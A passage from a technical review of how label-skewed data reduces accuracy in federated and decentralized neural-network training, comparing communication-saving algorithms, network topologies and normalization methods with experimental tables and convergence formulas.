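Lower thresholds generally improve accuracy on skewed data. At 5%, AlexNet and GoogLeNet are within about two points of their accuracy on IID data at the same threshold. At 30% and above, their accuracy is between 20% and 34%. On IID data, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and LeNet all stay above 71% at every threshold up to 40%, so the harm from a high threshold comes mainly from skew.

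Hsieh acknowledges that the trend has exceptions. GoogLeNet does worse at 2% than at 5%, 10% or 20%, although it communicates more at 2%. At 50%, AlexNet fails completely on IID data but reaches 22.2% on the exclusive partition.

Hsieh and colleagues varied the number of epochs at each of Deep Gradient Compression's four warm-up levels. A shorter warm-up saves more communication. Each cell gives percent accuracy on IID data, then on the exclusive partition.

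| Epochs per level | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.5 → 72.3 | 78.3 → 10.0 | 80.3 → 47.2 |
| 4 | 75.5 → 75.7 | 79.4 → 61.6 | 10.0 → 47.3 |
| 3 | 75.9 → 74.9 | 78.9 → 75.7 | 64.9 → 50.5 |
| 2 | 75.7 → 76.7 | 79.0 → 58.7 | 10.0 → 47.5 |
| 1 | 75.4 → 77.9 | 78.6 → 74.7 | 10.0 → 39.9 |

ResNet20 stays at 10.0% accuracy in every run on both partitions. The other networks show no steady benefit from a longer warm-up. On the exclusive partition, AlexNet does best with the shortest warm-up, which reaches its final level in epoch 5. AlexNet then holds back 99.9% of its updates in each step for the remaining 124 epochs. It still ends 2.9 points above full synchronization on the same partition, so delaying updates from skewed data does not always reduce accuracy.

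AlexNet was trained at a tenth of the other networks' learning rate, which may have protected it by keeping its unsent changes small compared with its weights. A low rate would not help in the same way under Gaia, where smaller changes take longer to reach the threshold. Hsieh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and AlexNet also differs from the other networks in its design.

### Is the problem universal?

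Hsieh and colleagues call the accuracy loss pervasive because, at default settings on CIFAR-10, all three communication-saving algorithms lost accuracy with all four networks. AlexNet's warm-up results show that the loss does not occur at every setting. AlexNet also kept its accuracy with Deep Gradient Compression when the researchers sorted only part of the data by label, but it lost 5.8 points with Gaia and 3.4 with FedAvg when they sorted just 20%. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet lost no accuracy with Deep Gradient Compression.

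The results support the narrower claim that each algorithm loses a lot of accuracy with some networks, and that good results on IID data don't indicate which ones.

Sattler and colleagues are more optimistic about sending only the largest updates. They rate these methods as robust to skewed data, meaning that training converges however the data is distributed, a definition that still allows some loss of accuracy. Their own method, sparse ternary compression, sends only the largest 1 in 400 changes, keeping their signs but replacing their sizes with a single average. The server compresses its replies in the same way, so communication falls by a factor of about 1,050 in each direction.

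On CIFAR-10, with one class per worker and all workers in every round, the method trained a simplified VGG11 network without batch normalization to 79.5% accuracy, about six points below the network's normal 85.5%. FedAvg with 400 local steps sent more data but did not converge. Frequent small messages can therefore preserve much more accuracy than occasional complete models, even when the small messages contain less data in total.

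The 79.5% is the highest accuracy reached during a training run without momentum. Hsieh and colleagues used momentum in all their runs, which may explain part of the disagreement. Sattler and colleagues found that momentum helped their method when most workers took part and minibatches were large enough, but hurt it when few workers took part and minibatches were small, especially on skewed data.

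Accuracy fell to 53.2% when only a tenth of the workers took part in each round. Workers then wait longer between rounds, and their unsent updates become more outdated. In another test, Sattler and colleagues kept five workers per round but increased the total number of workers, and accuracy fell steadily when each worker had two classes. Outdated updates could explain this, but so could missing classes, because five workers with two classes each often don't cover every class.

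### Adjusting communication to the skew

If Gaia loses accuracy because its copies specialize, limiting the specialization should prevent the loss. Hsieh and colleagues built SkewScout to do this during training. At regular intervals, a worker sends its model to another worker, which tests it on a sample of its own training images. The accuracy gap is the model's training accuracy at its original worker minus its accuracy at the other one, so a model with 60% accuracy at the first and 30% at the second has a gap of 30 points.

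With GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, the average gap under Gaia was 0.4 points on IID data and 39.6 on the exclusive partition. SkewScout responds to a large gap by choosing a setting that communicates more. It looks for the setting θ, such as Gaia's threshold, that minimizes

λ_A max(0, A(θ) − σ) + λ_C C(θ)/M

Here A(θ) is the latest accuracy gap measured with that setting, and σ is the largest gap the user will tolerate. C(θ) is the amount of communication, and M is the amount needed to send one whole model. The constants λ_A and λ_C weight the gap and the communication. When the gap is below σ, the first term is zero, so settings that communicate less have a lower objective. SkewScout searches by hill climbing, which moves to a neighbouring setting if that lowers the objective.

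Ideally, SkewScout would minimize the total communication needed to reach a target accuracy, but finding how many steps each setting needs takes a complete training run per setting. SkewScout uses the accuracy gap instead, which it can measure during a single run.

On CIFAR-10 with Gaia, SkewScout matched the accuracy of full synchronization with 9.6 times less communication under high skew and 34.1 times less under mild skew. The savings are smaller under high skew because workers must send more of their updates to preserve accuracy. SkewScout needed only 1.1 to 1.5 times as much communication as an ideal method that tried every setting beforehand and chose the one that preserved accuracy with the least communication.

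This result supports the idea that specialization lowers Gaia's accuracy, but not conclusively, because reducing the gap also means sending more updates, which could improve accuracy for other reasons.

The gap also predicts final accuracy imperfectly. For GoogLeNet, it was much smaller at a threshold of 2% than at higher thresholds, yet the model trained at 2% was less accurate than those trained at 5%, 10% and 20%. Some settings produce a large gap early in training but still end with a good model, so SkewScout may communicate more than necessary. A gap can appear when all workers have the same model, if one worker's classes are harder to recognize.

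Sending models between workers also adds communication, especially if every pair exchanges them. For data centers, Hsieh and colleagues propose hubs that combine and forward the models. In federated learning, the test could use the model each worker already downloads at the start of a round. Neither arrangement would help ResNet20, which does badly on the exclusive partition even with full synchronization.

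## Does the loss appear when workers exchange models only with neighbours?

Label skew also lowers accuracy when workers have no server and exchange models only with a few neighbours, even if they do so after every training step. In one experiment with extreme skew on a ring of 16 workers, standard decentralized training had 31 points lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than with IID data on the same ring. The pattern of links, which hardly matters on IID data, matters a lot under skew because information about a class may have to cross many links to reach a worker whose data lacks that class.

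### Training without a server

In decentralized SGD, each worker takes one gradient step on its own images and then averages its model with its neighbours' models:

w^k ← Σ_j M_kj (w^j − η g_j)

The mixing matrix M holds the fixed weights of this average. M_kj is the weight that worker k gives to worker j's model, and it is zero if the two have no link. Every row and column sums to 1, so averaging doesn't change the mean of all the models. On a ring with equal weights, a worker gives 1/3 to its own model and 1/3 to each neighbour's. If every worker gives equal weight to all the models, the method is the same as full synchronization.

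The consensus distance measures disagreement between workers as the average squared distance between their weights and the mean of those weights. The spectral gap measures how fast a network removes this disagreement. It is the fraction by which the slowest-fading differences would shrink in each round if workers stopped training and only averaged with their neighbours. The gap is 1 when every worker is linked to every other, about 0.13 on a ring of ten and 0.0013 on a ring of 100.

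Under label skew, each worker's gradient pulls its model toward the worker's own classes, and one round of averaging on a sparse network can't cancel these pulls. If the pulls stay constant, the differences between models grow until averaging removes as much in each round as training adds. The differences can reach about seven times those created by a single step on a ring of ten workers, and 77 times on a ring of 32.

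The workers then compute gradients at different weights, which can bias the result in the same way as client drift. In the earlier example with losses 0.5w² and 4.5(w − 1)², suppose that after every step each worker keeps 75% of its own model and takes 25% of the other's. At a learning rate of 0.1, the models settle at 0.76 and 0.92. Their average, 0.84, misses the joint optimum of 0.9 by as much as FedAvg does with two local steps. If each worker instead mixes the two models equally, both reach 0.9.

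*Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD* (2026) derives this bias for a fixed learning rate. The bias comes only from differences between workers. It disappears on a fully connected network and is larger on sparse ones.

### Ten workers with one class each

Suppose ten workers each hold a different one of ten classes. Alone, each has a label distance of 1.8. On a ring, a worker and its two neighbours hold three classes in equal shares, so their combined label distance is 3 × (1/3 − 0.1) + 7 × 0.1 = 1.4. A second round of averaging before the next gradient step would bring in two more classes and lower the distance to 1.0, but it would double the communication. If all ten workers were linked to each other, the distance would be 0.

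The output-layer biases from the earlier example behave the same way. With one class per worker, one step raises the bias of a worker's own class by 0.9 and lowers the others by 0.1 each. After averaging on the ring, each worker has three biases that are 0.23 higher and seven that are 0.1 lower. Averaging over the full group cancels all the changes.

### Choosing neighbours that hold the missing classes

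In *D-Cliques*, Bellet, Kermarrec and Lavoie (2021) used this idea to design the network. They first compared a ring, a grid and a fully connected network using a linear classifier on MNIST. On IID data, all three converged at nearly the same speed. On skewed data, the ring and the grid converged much more slowly, and accuracy varied more between workers.

One remedy is to arrange workers in cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, so that each clique has about the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. The procedure starts with random cliques, then repeatedly picks two and swaps one worker from each if that lowers the sum of all the cliques' distances from the overall mix. For 100 workers in cliques of ten, this takes less than six seconds on a laptop and usually brings the distances close to zero. Whoever runs the procedure must know every worker's class shares.

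A few links between cliques keep the workers' models similar across the whole network. With 1,000 workers and one link between each pair of cliques, a worker has 18.9 links on average, compared with 999 if every worker were linked to every other.

The links between cliques bring back some bias, because a worker whose neighbour outside the clique holds dog images counts dogs twice when it averages gradients. Bellet and colleagues therefore average gradients only within a clique, but average models over all neighbours. This method, called Clique Averaging, doubles the number of messages. On CIFAR-10, momentum sped up training with Clique Averaging but slowed it without.

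With 100 workers, most of them holding two classes, D-Cliques converged almost as fast as a fully connected network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also did so when each worker held only one class. These results are mostly learning curves, so they are better evidence about convergence speed than about final accuracy.

However, neighbours that cover all the classes are not enough for fast convergence. Bellet and colleagues also built random networks in which every worker's neighbours covered all ten classes, and corrected the gradients in a similar way. On CIFAR-10, these networks still converged much more slowly than D-Cliques. The cliques probably helped because a worker's neighbours in a clique are also connected to each other, which keeps their models similar. Removing five of the 45 links in each clique also slowed CIFAR-10 training considerably.

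### How large is the loss on a ring?

Aketi and Roy (2023), in *Cross-feature Contrastive Loss for Decentralized Deep Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, report the most useful baseline, which is standard decentralized training on IID data over the same ring. They trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using EvoNorm layers that do not depend on minibatch statistics, and then averaged all the workers' models. The averaged model's test accuracy was 89.6% with 16 workers and 88.1% with 32.

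The table gives losses in percentage points relative to that baseline, at two values of the Dirichlet parameter alpha. Each figure averages three runs.

| Method | 16 workers, 0.1 | 16 workers, 0.01 | 32 workers, 0.1 | 32 workers, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard momentum | 9.0 | 30.8 | 11.7 | 35.1 |
| Quasi-global momentum | 3.7 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 12.4 |
| Quasi-global momentum and contrastive loss | 3.0 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 10.5 |

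Workers synchronized after every step, so local training between synchronizations can't explain these losses. The results for the most skewed data are uncertain because they varied widely between runs. With 16 workers and an alpha of 0.01, the standard deviation was 9.6 points for standard momentum and 7.0 for quasi-global momentum.

### Correcting momentum

Quasi-global momentum addresses a bias that also affects FedAvg, where only a worker's own gradients build up in its momentum. Lin, Karimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Global Momentum*, instead build it from the model's actual movement. (This is a different group from the Lin and colleagues who designed Deep Gradient Compression.) After each round, a worker computes

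d = (w_old − w_new)/η, then m ← μm + (1 − μ)d

where w_new is its model after averaging with its neighbours. The momentum m then includes the neighbours' updates, at no extra communication cost.

On a ring of 16 workers with an alpha of 0.1, this raised ResNet20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.5% to 82.2%. Sharing ordinary momentum among all workers at every step gave 81.2%, which supports the view that one-sided momentum contributed to the accuracy loss. On ImageNet, with the same ring and alpha, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 56.5%, still 13 points below central training on IID data.

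Quasi-global momentum is 10 points less accurate than central training in this CIFAR-10 experiment, but only 3.7 points less accurate than the baseline in Aketi and Roy's. Part of the difference comes from the baselines, since IID training on a ring is itself less accurate than central training. In addition, Lin and colleagues average the accuracies of the workers' separate models, whereas Aketi and Roy measure the accuracy of one averaged model.

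When Lin and colleagues had all 16 workers average their models equally after every step but keep separate momentum, accuracy was only 71.2%, lower than on the ring. This is hard to explain, because with equal averaging, separate momentum terms have the same combined effect as a single shared one, so the run should have matched ordinary central training. Something else in the setup probably lowered its accuracy, and may have affected the other skewed runs too.

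### Tracking the average update

Tracking methods correct the gradient itself. In gradient tracking, each worker keeps an estimate y_k of the average gradient over all workers and uses it in place of its own gradient:

y_k ← Σ_j M_kj y_j + g_k(new) − g_k(old)

The estimates always add up to the sum of the workers' current gradients. As the gradients change less, repeated averaging therefore brings every estimate close to the average gradient across all workers. This average includes data from classes that none of a worker's neighbours hold. However, workers must send their estimates as well as their models.

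*Global Update Tracking* (Aketi, Hashemi and Roy, 2023) tracks changes to the model instead. Each worker stores the information it needs about its neighbours' models and sends only its latest update, so communication does not increase.

The next table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 with a ring of 16 workers. The drop is the difference in accuracy between mild and extreme skew.

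| Method | Alpha = 1 | Alpha = 0.01 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 84.2 | 54.7 | 29.5 |
| No momentum, with tracking | 84.7 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| Quasi-global momentum | 88.2 | 79.9 | 8.4 |
| Quasi-global momentum, with tracking | 88.2 | 81.0 | 7.2 |

Tracking halves the accuracy drop without momentum, but helps little when combined with quasi-global momentum. The two methods probably correct much of the same error, since both add information from neighbours to a worker's step.

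### Keeping features alike

Aketi and Roy's contrastive loss penalizes disagreement between models. Each worker runs its own images through its own model and its neighbours' models, and one penalty discourages differences between the resulting features. Another penalty pulls each image's features toward the neighbourhood's average for its class.

With 16 workers and an alpha of 0.01, the penalty on differences between models by itself raised accuracy from 77.2% to 80.6%. The class penalty alone gave 77.8%, and both together gave 81.3%. Most of the gain seems to come from keeping neighbouring models similar, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the baseline runs varied widely. The method adds almost no communication, but on a ring the extra passes through neighbours' models take up 35% to 40% of all computation.

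A large loss remains on harder datasets. At the same skew and ring size, the full method's accuracy was 13.2 points below the IID baseline on CIFAR-100 and 21.3 points below it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

### Does theory predict these losses?

Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*, prove how skew and sparse links combine. For strongly convex losses, the bound on the error after T steps includes the term

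L ζ² / (μ² p² T²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. L and μ are the highest and lowest curvature, and ζ is the typical size of the workers' gradients at the joint optimum. The mixing parameter p, which is closely related to the spectral gap, is the fraction by which averaging is guaranteed to reduce the consensus distance. It is 1 for a fully connected network, where this term disappears. For n workers, it is proportional to 1/n on a torus (a grid whose opposite edges are joined) and to 1/n² on a ring.

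Doubling the size of a large ring should therefore roughly quadruple the number of steps this term requires. Koloskova and colleagues also prove a lower bound with a similar dependence on ζ and p, so a better analysis can't remove the effect for this algorithm. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) refines the part of the bound due to gradient noise, but its skew term still grows as (1 − p)/p².

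These bounds concern the number of training steps, not test accuracy, and they fit the measured accuracy losses only loosely. Going from 16 to 32 workers on a ring lowers p by a factor of nearly four, but in Aketi and Roy's most skewed runs, the accuracy loss rose only from 30.8 to 35.1 points with standard momentum and did not rise with quasi-global momentum. The larger ring also took half as many steps, because the number of epochs and each worker's minibatch size stayed the same.

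The spectral gap also fails to rank networks correctly by accuracy. Aketi and Roy trained 32 workers on three networks, including the Dyck graph, a symmetric network with three links per worker. They used standard momentum on IID data and quasi-global momentum on skewed data. The table gives accuracy in percent. The spectral gaps follow from the mixing weights, assuming the torus is four workers by eight.

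| Network | Neighbours | Spectral gap | IID | Alpha = 0.1 | Alpha = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.01 | 88.1 | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Dyck graph | 3 | 0.19 | 88.9 | 86.2 | 78.2 |
| Torus | 4 | 0.12 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 81.7 |

On IID data, accuracy differs by less than a point between the networks. Under extreme skew it differs by 6 points, and the torus does best even though the Dyck graph has the larger spectral gap. Aketi and colleagues found the same order in their own runs.

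A theory from Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues (2022), in *Refined Convergence and Topology Learning for Decentralized SGD with Heterogeneous Data*, can account for this order. They replace each worker's own skew with neighbourhood heterogeneity, which measures how far the average gradient in a worker's neighbourhood is from the overall gradient. Under label skew, its main part is proportional to the sum over classes of

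(class share in the neighbourhood − overall share)²

averaged over workers. In the example with ten one-class workers, this sum is 0.90 for a worker alone, 0.23 on the ring and 0 in the full group. A torus worker averages five models and a Dyck worker only four, so with random placement its neighbourhood is usually closer to the overall mix.

The theory also implies that a sparse network can work well if its workers are arranged suitably. For example, a ring can alternate between two opposite kinds of worker, with each worker giving half the weight to its own model and a quarter to each neighbour's. Each kind then gets half the weight in every neighbourhood, so the differences between them cancel, however large those differences are.

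Le Bars and colleagues use this measure to choose links, adding at most one incoming and one outgoing link per worker at a time. They tested the method on 100 workers with about two classes each. On CIFAR-10, two neighbours per worker were too few, but with ten, training was nearly as fast as on a fully connected network. It was also faster than on a standard network that had 14 neighbours per worker and better connectivity, but whose links were chosen without considering classes. The method also beat D-Cliques, although they ran D-Cliques without Clique Averaging.

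### Recent results

Occasional global averaging may remove much of the harm from sparse links. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (2025) reports that averaging all workers' models once brought decentralized training close to federated learning, even with skewed data and very little communication. It also proves that the merged model can converge as fast as parallel SGD. The average of the workers' models may therefore remain good even when sparse links leave the individual models inaccurate. Federated learning also loses accuracy to skew, so matching it does not mean matching the accuracy reached on IID data.

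An earlier study, *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning* (2021), found that keeping the consensus distance low during the critical first phase of training was enough to close the final accuracy gap to central training. That study mainly concerns IID data, where the workers' models are easier to keep similar.

Combining sparse links with other ways of saving communication is still difficult under skew. *LoDAdaC* (2026) tested a method that also compresses messages and lets workers take up to 50 local steps between exchanges. On CIFAR-10 split with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, the method converged more slowly than on IID data but reached similar accuracy. With the stronger skew of 0.5, many runs failed to reach an adequate accuracy. The paper concludes that very strong skew will probably require other methods.

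## Why do networks with batch normalization fail even under full synchronization?

Batch normalization makes a network's output for one image depend on the other images in the minibatch. On an exclusive partition, those images all come from the worker's own classes, so combining the workers' gradients at every step no longer reproduces training on pooled data. This is why ResNet20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 83.7% to 44.3% even under full synchronization, while the three networks without batch normalization lose almost no accuracy.

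Hsieh and colleagues found the same problem in every network with batch normalization that they studied, including Inception-v3 and BN-LeNet, which is LeNet with a batch normalization layer after each convolutional layer. *On Using Large-Batches in Federated Learning* (2025) reports similar results. Under full synchronization, ResNet50 reached an accuracy of 82.5% on IID CIFAR-10 data and 65.4% on skewed data, while AlexNet lost only half a point on Caltech101, another image dataset. VGG11 lost 12.9 points on CIFAR-100, but that network comes in versions with and without batch normalization, so the cause is less clear.

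### One formula for training, another for testing

A convolutional layer produces many channels, each holding the responses to one learned pattern. For each channel, batch normalization computes the mean μ_B and variance σ_B² over the minibatch and rescales every activation x:

x̂ = (x − μ_B)/√(σ_B² + ε), then y = γx̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. The rescaling keeps activations in a steady range, which allows higher learning rates and faster training.

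At test time, a prediction shouldn't depend on which other images happen to be in the batch. The layer therefore uses running averages that it collected during training:

μ ← αμ + (1 − α)μ_B, and likewise for σ²

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

The two formulas nearly agree if each training minibatch is a large enough random sample of all the data.

### One channel and two workers

Suppose worker 1 has only cat images and worker 2 has only dog images, in equal numbers. In one channel, the activations average 0 for cats and 4 for dogs, with a variance of 1 for each, so the channel separates the two classes well. But during training, each worker subtracts its own mean, so both classes end up with a mean of 0 and the next layer can't learn to use the difference.

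At test time, the layer uses statistics for all the data. The pooled mean is 2 and the pooled variance is 1 + 2² = 5, so the mean for cats becomes (0 − 2)/√5 = −0.89 and the mean for dogs becomes +0.89. The next layer receives two separate clusters, but in training it received both classes centred on 0.

| Stage | Average cat | Average dog |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | 0 | 4 |
| Training, separate workers | 0 | 0 |
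| Training, pooled data | −0.89 | +0.89 |
| Testing, pooled statistics | −0.89 | +0.89 |
| Testing, averaged statistics | −2 | +2 |

The last row shows a further error. FedAvg simply averages the workers' variances, which gives 1 here instead of 5. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Batch Normalisation*, point out that this leaves out the distance between the workers' means. Apart from a small sample correction, the right formula is

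σ² = Σ (n_k/n) [σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²]

This error is probably a minor part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues put the simple average back into their own method, accuracy on mildly skewed CIFAR-10 data fell by only 0.3 points.

The loss of separation during training is more serious. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) also finds that, for a one-layer network and normally distributed data, normalizing with each worker's own statistics makes the data less separable.

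In the ResNet20 experiment, each worker had two classes, so normalization preserved the difference between those two and removed only their differences from other workers' classes. With one class per worker, normalization leaves only the variation within that class. This may be why ResNet20 did not converge at all with ten one-class workers.

### Do the workers' statistics really differ that much?

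Hsieh and colleagues compared the minibatch means of two workers in the first layer of BN-LeNet. For each channel, they averaged the means over 100 minibatches, then divided the difference between the workers by the average of the two. This relative difference ranged from 6% to 61% across channels on skewed data and from 1% to 5% on IID data. The variances followed the same trend.

This measure would be 200% in the example with cats and dogs, so the example exaggerates what happens in a first layer. BN-LeNet still lost 13.4 points of accuracy with these two workers under full synchronization.

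The differences between the workers' minibatch statistics and the global ones also persist during training. *Making Batch Normalization Great in Federated Deep Learning* (Zhong, Chen and Chao, 2023) tracked a network whose workers averaged their models after every step. The two sets of statistics were still far apart late in training, although the average training loss converged. The workers had learned to fit their data using their own minibatch statistics, which are not available at test time.

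### Why averaging the gradients doesn't help

The other images in a minibatch also affect the gradient. Let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to the normalized activation of image i. The gradient that reaches the layers below is

∂ℓ/∂x_i = [g_i − mean(g) − x̂_i · mean(g·x̂)] / √(σ_B² + ε)

where both means cover the whole minibatch.

Suppose g is +1 for every cat, meaning that a lower activation would reduce the loss, and −1 for every dog. At the worker with only cats, mean(g) is 1, and mean(g·x̂) is 0 because normalized activations average zero. The gradient is therefore 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 for every cat, and it is also 0 for every dog at the other worker. In a mixed minibatch, mean(g) is 0, and the gradient is (1 − 0.8)/√5 = 0.09 for an average cat and −0.09 for an average dog, so training on pooled data would push the two classes further apart. Separate workers never compute these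 nonzero gradients, so they can't recover them by exchanging gradients, however often they exchange them.

Wang, Shi and Chang (2023), in *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?*, build a convergence analysis on this difference. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who studied average drift.) For each worker k, B_k limits how far the gradient computed with the worker's own statistics can be from the gradient computed with global ones. With K workers taking T steps each, the squared gradient of the overall loss, averaged over training, is at most

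C/√(TK) + 6 Σ (n_k/n) B_k²

Here C combines the effects of the starting point and of the differences between workers. The first effect shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. The second disappears if the data is IID or if the network doesn't use minibatch statistics. Wang and colleagues conclude that batch normalization leads training to a biased solution. An upper bound alone can't prove that, but the example with cats and dogs shows that the averaged gradient can be wrong.

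Their method, FedTAN, makes workers share their statistics during the first local step of each round:

1. At each batch normalization layer, the workers send their channel means to the server, which returns the average.
2. Each worker computes its variance around this shared mean, and the server averages the variances. This gives the correct pooled variance.
3. When the workers compute gradients, from the last layer back to the first, they also average the gradients with respect to the means and variances.

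With L batch normalization layers, a round takes 3L + 1 exchanges, or 58 for a ResNet20 with 19 of them. The messages add only about 1% to the data sent, but workers have to wait for each exchange.

Wang and colleagues tested ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with five workers and five local steps per round. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | IID | Two classes per worker |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with batch normalization | 91.4 | 45.9 |
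| Shared means and variances only | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| FedTAN | 91.3 | 87.7 |
| FedAvg with group normalization | 88.4 | 82.7 |
| Each worker keeps its own statistics | 91.3 | 19.4 |

Sharing the means and variances recovers 30 of the 45 lost accuracy points, and sharing their gradients recovers about 12 more, so both mismatches matter. FedTAN still loses 3.6 points. It matches the statistics in only one of the five local steps, and it doesn't prevent ordinary client drift. Keeping the statistics at each worker gives about 20% accuracy, so these models recognize little beyond their own worker's two classes.

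### Normalizing each image separately

A simpler solution is to stop using minibatch statistics. Group normalization divides neighbouring channels into groups and computes one mean and variance per group for each image. Other images then don't affect the normalization, so under full synchronization the averaged gradient is correct again. Hsieh and colleagues replaced batch normalization in BN-LeNet with group normalization, using groups of two channels. With five workers that had no classes in common, full synchronization reached 79.2% accuracy, as good as on IID data.

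Group normalization reduces the accuracy loss from reduced communication but doesn't eliminate it. When it replaced batch normalization, the loss fell from 25.1 to 14.4 points for Gaia, from 28.7 to 8.9 for FedAvg and from 68.9 to 8.7 for Deep Gradient Compression.

Hsieh and colleagues also tried batch renormalization, which corrects the minibatch statistics toward running global estimates during training. Two settings limit the correction, and the limits loosen as training proceeds. With two workers and full synchronization, batch renormalization reached 75.3% accuracy on skewed data, compared with 65.4% for batch normalization. That is 2.8 points below its accuracy on IID data, probably because it still depends partly on the minibatch.

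### Is group normalization always the better choice?

Many later studies of federated learning adopted group normalization by default. Zhong and colleagues don't dispute that batch normalization can fail, but they object that the original evidence covers only extreme skew and a narrow range of local steps. In their own test, five workers each held two CIFAR-10 classes and averaged their models after every step. ResNet20 reached 42.9% accuracy with batch normalization, compared with 89.3% in central training. With group normalization, the two results were 87.4% and 87.5%.

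Zhong and colleagues then varied the skew and the number of local steps, from 1 to 2,500. Group normalization was more accurate only when extreme skew coincided with frequent communication, and batch normalization was more accurate in many other settings. When total training stayed the same, more local steps lowered accuracy with group normalization, as expected from client drift, but tended to raise it with batch normalization. They call this result unexpected and leave the explanation open.

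The evidence that more local steps help is mixed. ResNet20's accuracy fell from 31.3% with 5 local steps to 22.8% with 1,000 in Hsieh and colleagues' runs, which also used five workers, two classes per worker and 128 epochs. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Zhong and colleagues used, which may explain the difference.

The results in *On Using Large-Batches in Federated Learning* fit Zhong and colleagues' finding better. On skewed data, ResNet50 was slightly more accurate with FedAvg (67.3%) than with full synchronization (65.4%), while VGG11 and AlexNet fell to 31.2% and 23.8% with FedAvg.

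The dispute is partly about which accuracies to compare. When Zhong and colleagues trained ResNet18 on ImageNet with 100 workers and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, accuracy was 48.3% with batch normalization and only 33.3% with group normalization. Batch normalization is therefore the better choice of the two in this setting. But without IID runs, we can't tell which network lost more accuracy to label skew, and group normalization is often less accurate in central training too.

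Zhong and colleagues' remedy, FixBN, keeps batch normalization. Workers train as usual for the first half of the rounds, then freeze the averaged statistics and use them for both training and testing. In the example, cats and dogs would land at −2 and +2 in both training and testing, so the next layer could learn to tell them apart. Each image's output would also no longer depend on the other images in its batch.

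In Wang and colleagues' setting, FixBN matched FedTAN's 87.7% accuracy with 10,000 exchanges instead of 580,000. Because FixBN leaves the architecture unchanged, this is strong evidence that mismatched statistics cause most of ResNet20's failure.

With 100 local steps and two classes per worker, FixBN reached 76.6% accuracy, group normalization 59.7% and batch normalization 54.0%. The same network without normalization layers, using a special initialization called Fixup, reached 70.7%, so group normalization was not the best of the simple replacements in this test.

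### Layer normalization with one class per worker

Layer normalization computes a single mean and variance across all the channels of an image. Hsieh and colleagues did not test it, but they expected it to suit convolutional networks poorly because it treats all channels as equally important. *Understanding the Role of Layer Normalization in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (Zhang, Beitollahi and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless reported large accuracy gains. The table shows percent accuracy for a small convolutional network trained with FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with ten workers.

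| Normalization | One class per worker | Two classes | Dirichlet, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 71.8 | 73.1 |
| Batch | 9.6 | 24.6 | 58.8 |
| Group | 77.2 | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| Layer | 77.7 | 77.7 | 79.9 |
| Feature | 77.1 | 76.7 | 78.1 |

With layer normalization, accuracy is 2.2 points lower with one class per worker than on the Dirichlet partition, compared with 16.3 points lower without any normalization. In the main comparison of federated methods, layer normalization raised accuracy with one class per worker from 55.0% to 87.2%.

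These gains are relative to a network with no normalization at all, so avoiding minibatch statistics can't explain them. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the way a one-class worker reduces its loss. For an image of class k with features h, the loss is

ℓ = log Σ exp((w_c − w_k)·h)

Suppose each of the nine other classes scores 1 below the correct one. The loss is then log(1 + 9e⁻¹) = 1.46. Doubling the length of h doubles every gap and lowers the loss to 0.80, although the features distinguish the classes no better than before. The worker can keep lowering the loss this way indefinitely.

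After a worker trained on a single class, the features of 20 images from different classes lay almost on one line. The largest singular value of their feature matrix was about 1,900, and the next was 6.9. Layer normalization keeps the length of the features fixed, so the worker has to change their direction instead. Feature normalization fixes the length only once, just before the output layer, and achieves nearly the same accuracy as layer normalization in the small network.

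Layer normalization also improved central training, so some of its benefit is unrelated to label skew. Feature normalization did not improve central training, and its advantage in federated training faded as the data became more evenly mixed. The feature normalization results are therefore better evidence that controlling feature length counteracts label skew.

Layer normalization does not always work so well. In Zhong and colleagues' test with two classes per worker and 100 local steps, it reached 54.5% accuracy, only slightly more than batch normalization. The networks and training settings differ too much between studies to identify the reason.

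### Many workers and less extreme partitions

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 100 workers, of which ten trained in each round. When the Dirichlet parameter fell from 0.6 to 0.1, batch normalization lost the least accuracy on CIFAR-10, dropping 6.2 points compared with 7.0 for group normalization and 7.9 for layer normalization. On Tiny ImageNet, with 500 workers and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, batch normalization reached 21.6% accuracy and group normalization 14.9%.

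Their own method, hybrid batch normalization, has each worker compute its statistics with the shared model before training, and the server combines them using the correct variance formula. During training, each channel uses a learned mixture of minibatch and global statistics. The method was the most accurate on every partition. On CIFAR-10 with a parameter of 0.1, it reached 71.6%, compared with 69.6% for ordinary batch normalization. But its accuracy fell by 6.7 points between the two levels of skew, so its advantage over batch normalization is not specific to strong skew.

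Small minibatches cause a separate problem, because a few images give poor estimates of the mean and variance even on IID data. On CIFAR-100 with a parameter of 0.6, reducing the minibatch from 32 images to 2 lowered accuracy by 5.7 points with batch normalization and by 2.2 points with the hybrid version. In *Population Normalization for Federated Learning*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) also blame both workers' limited resources and differences in their data for batch normalization's failures.

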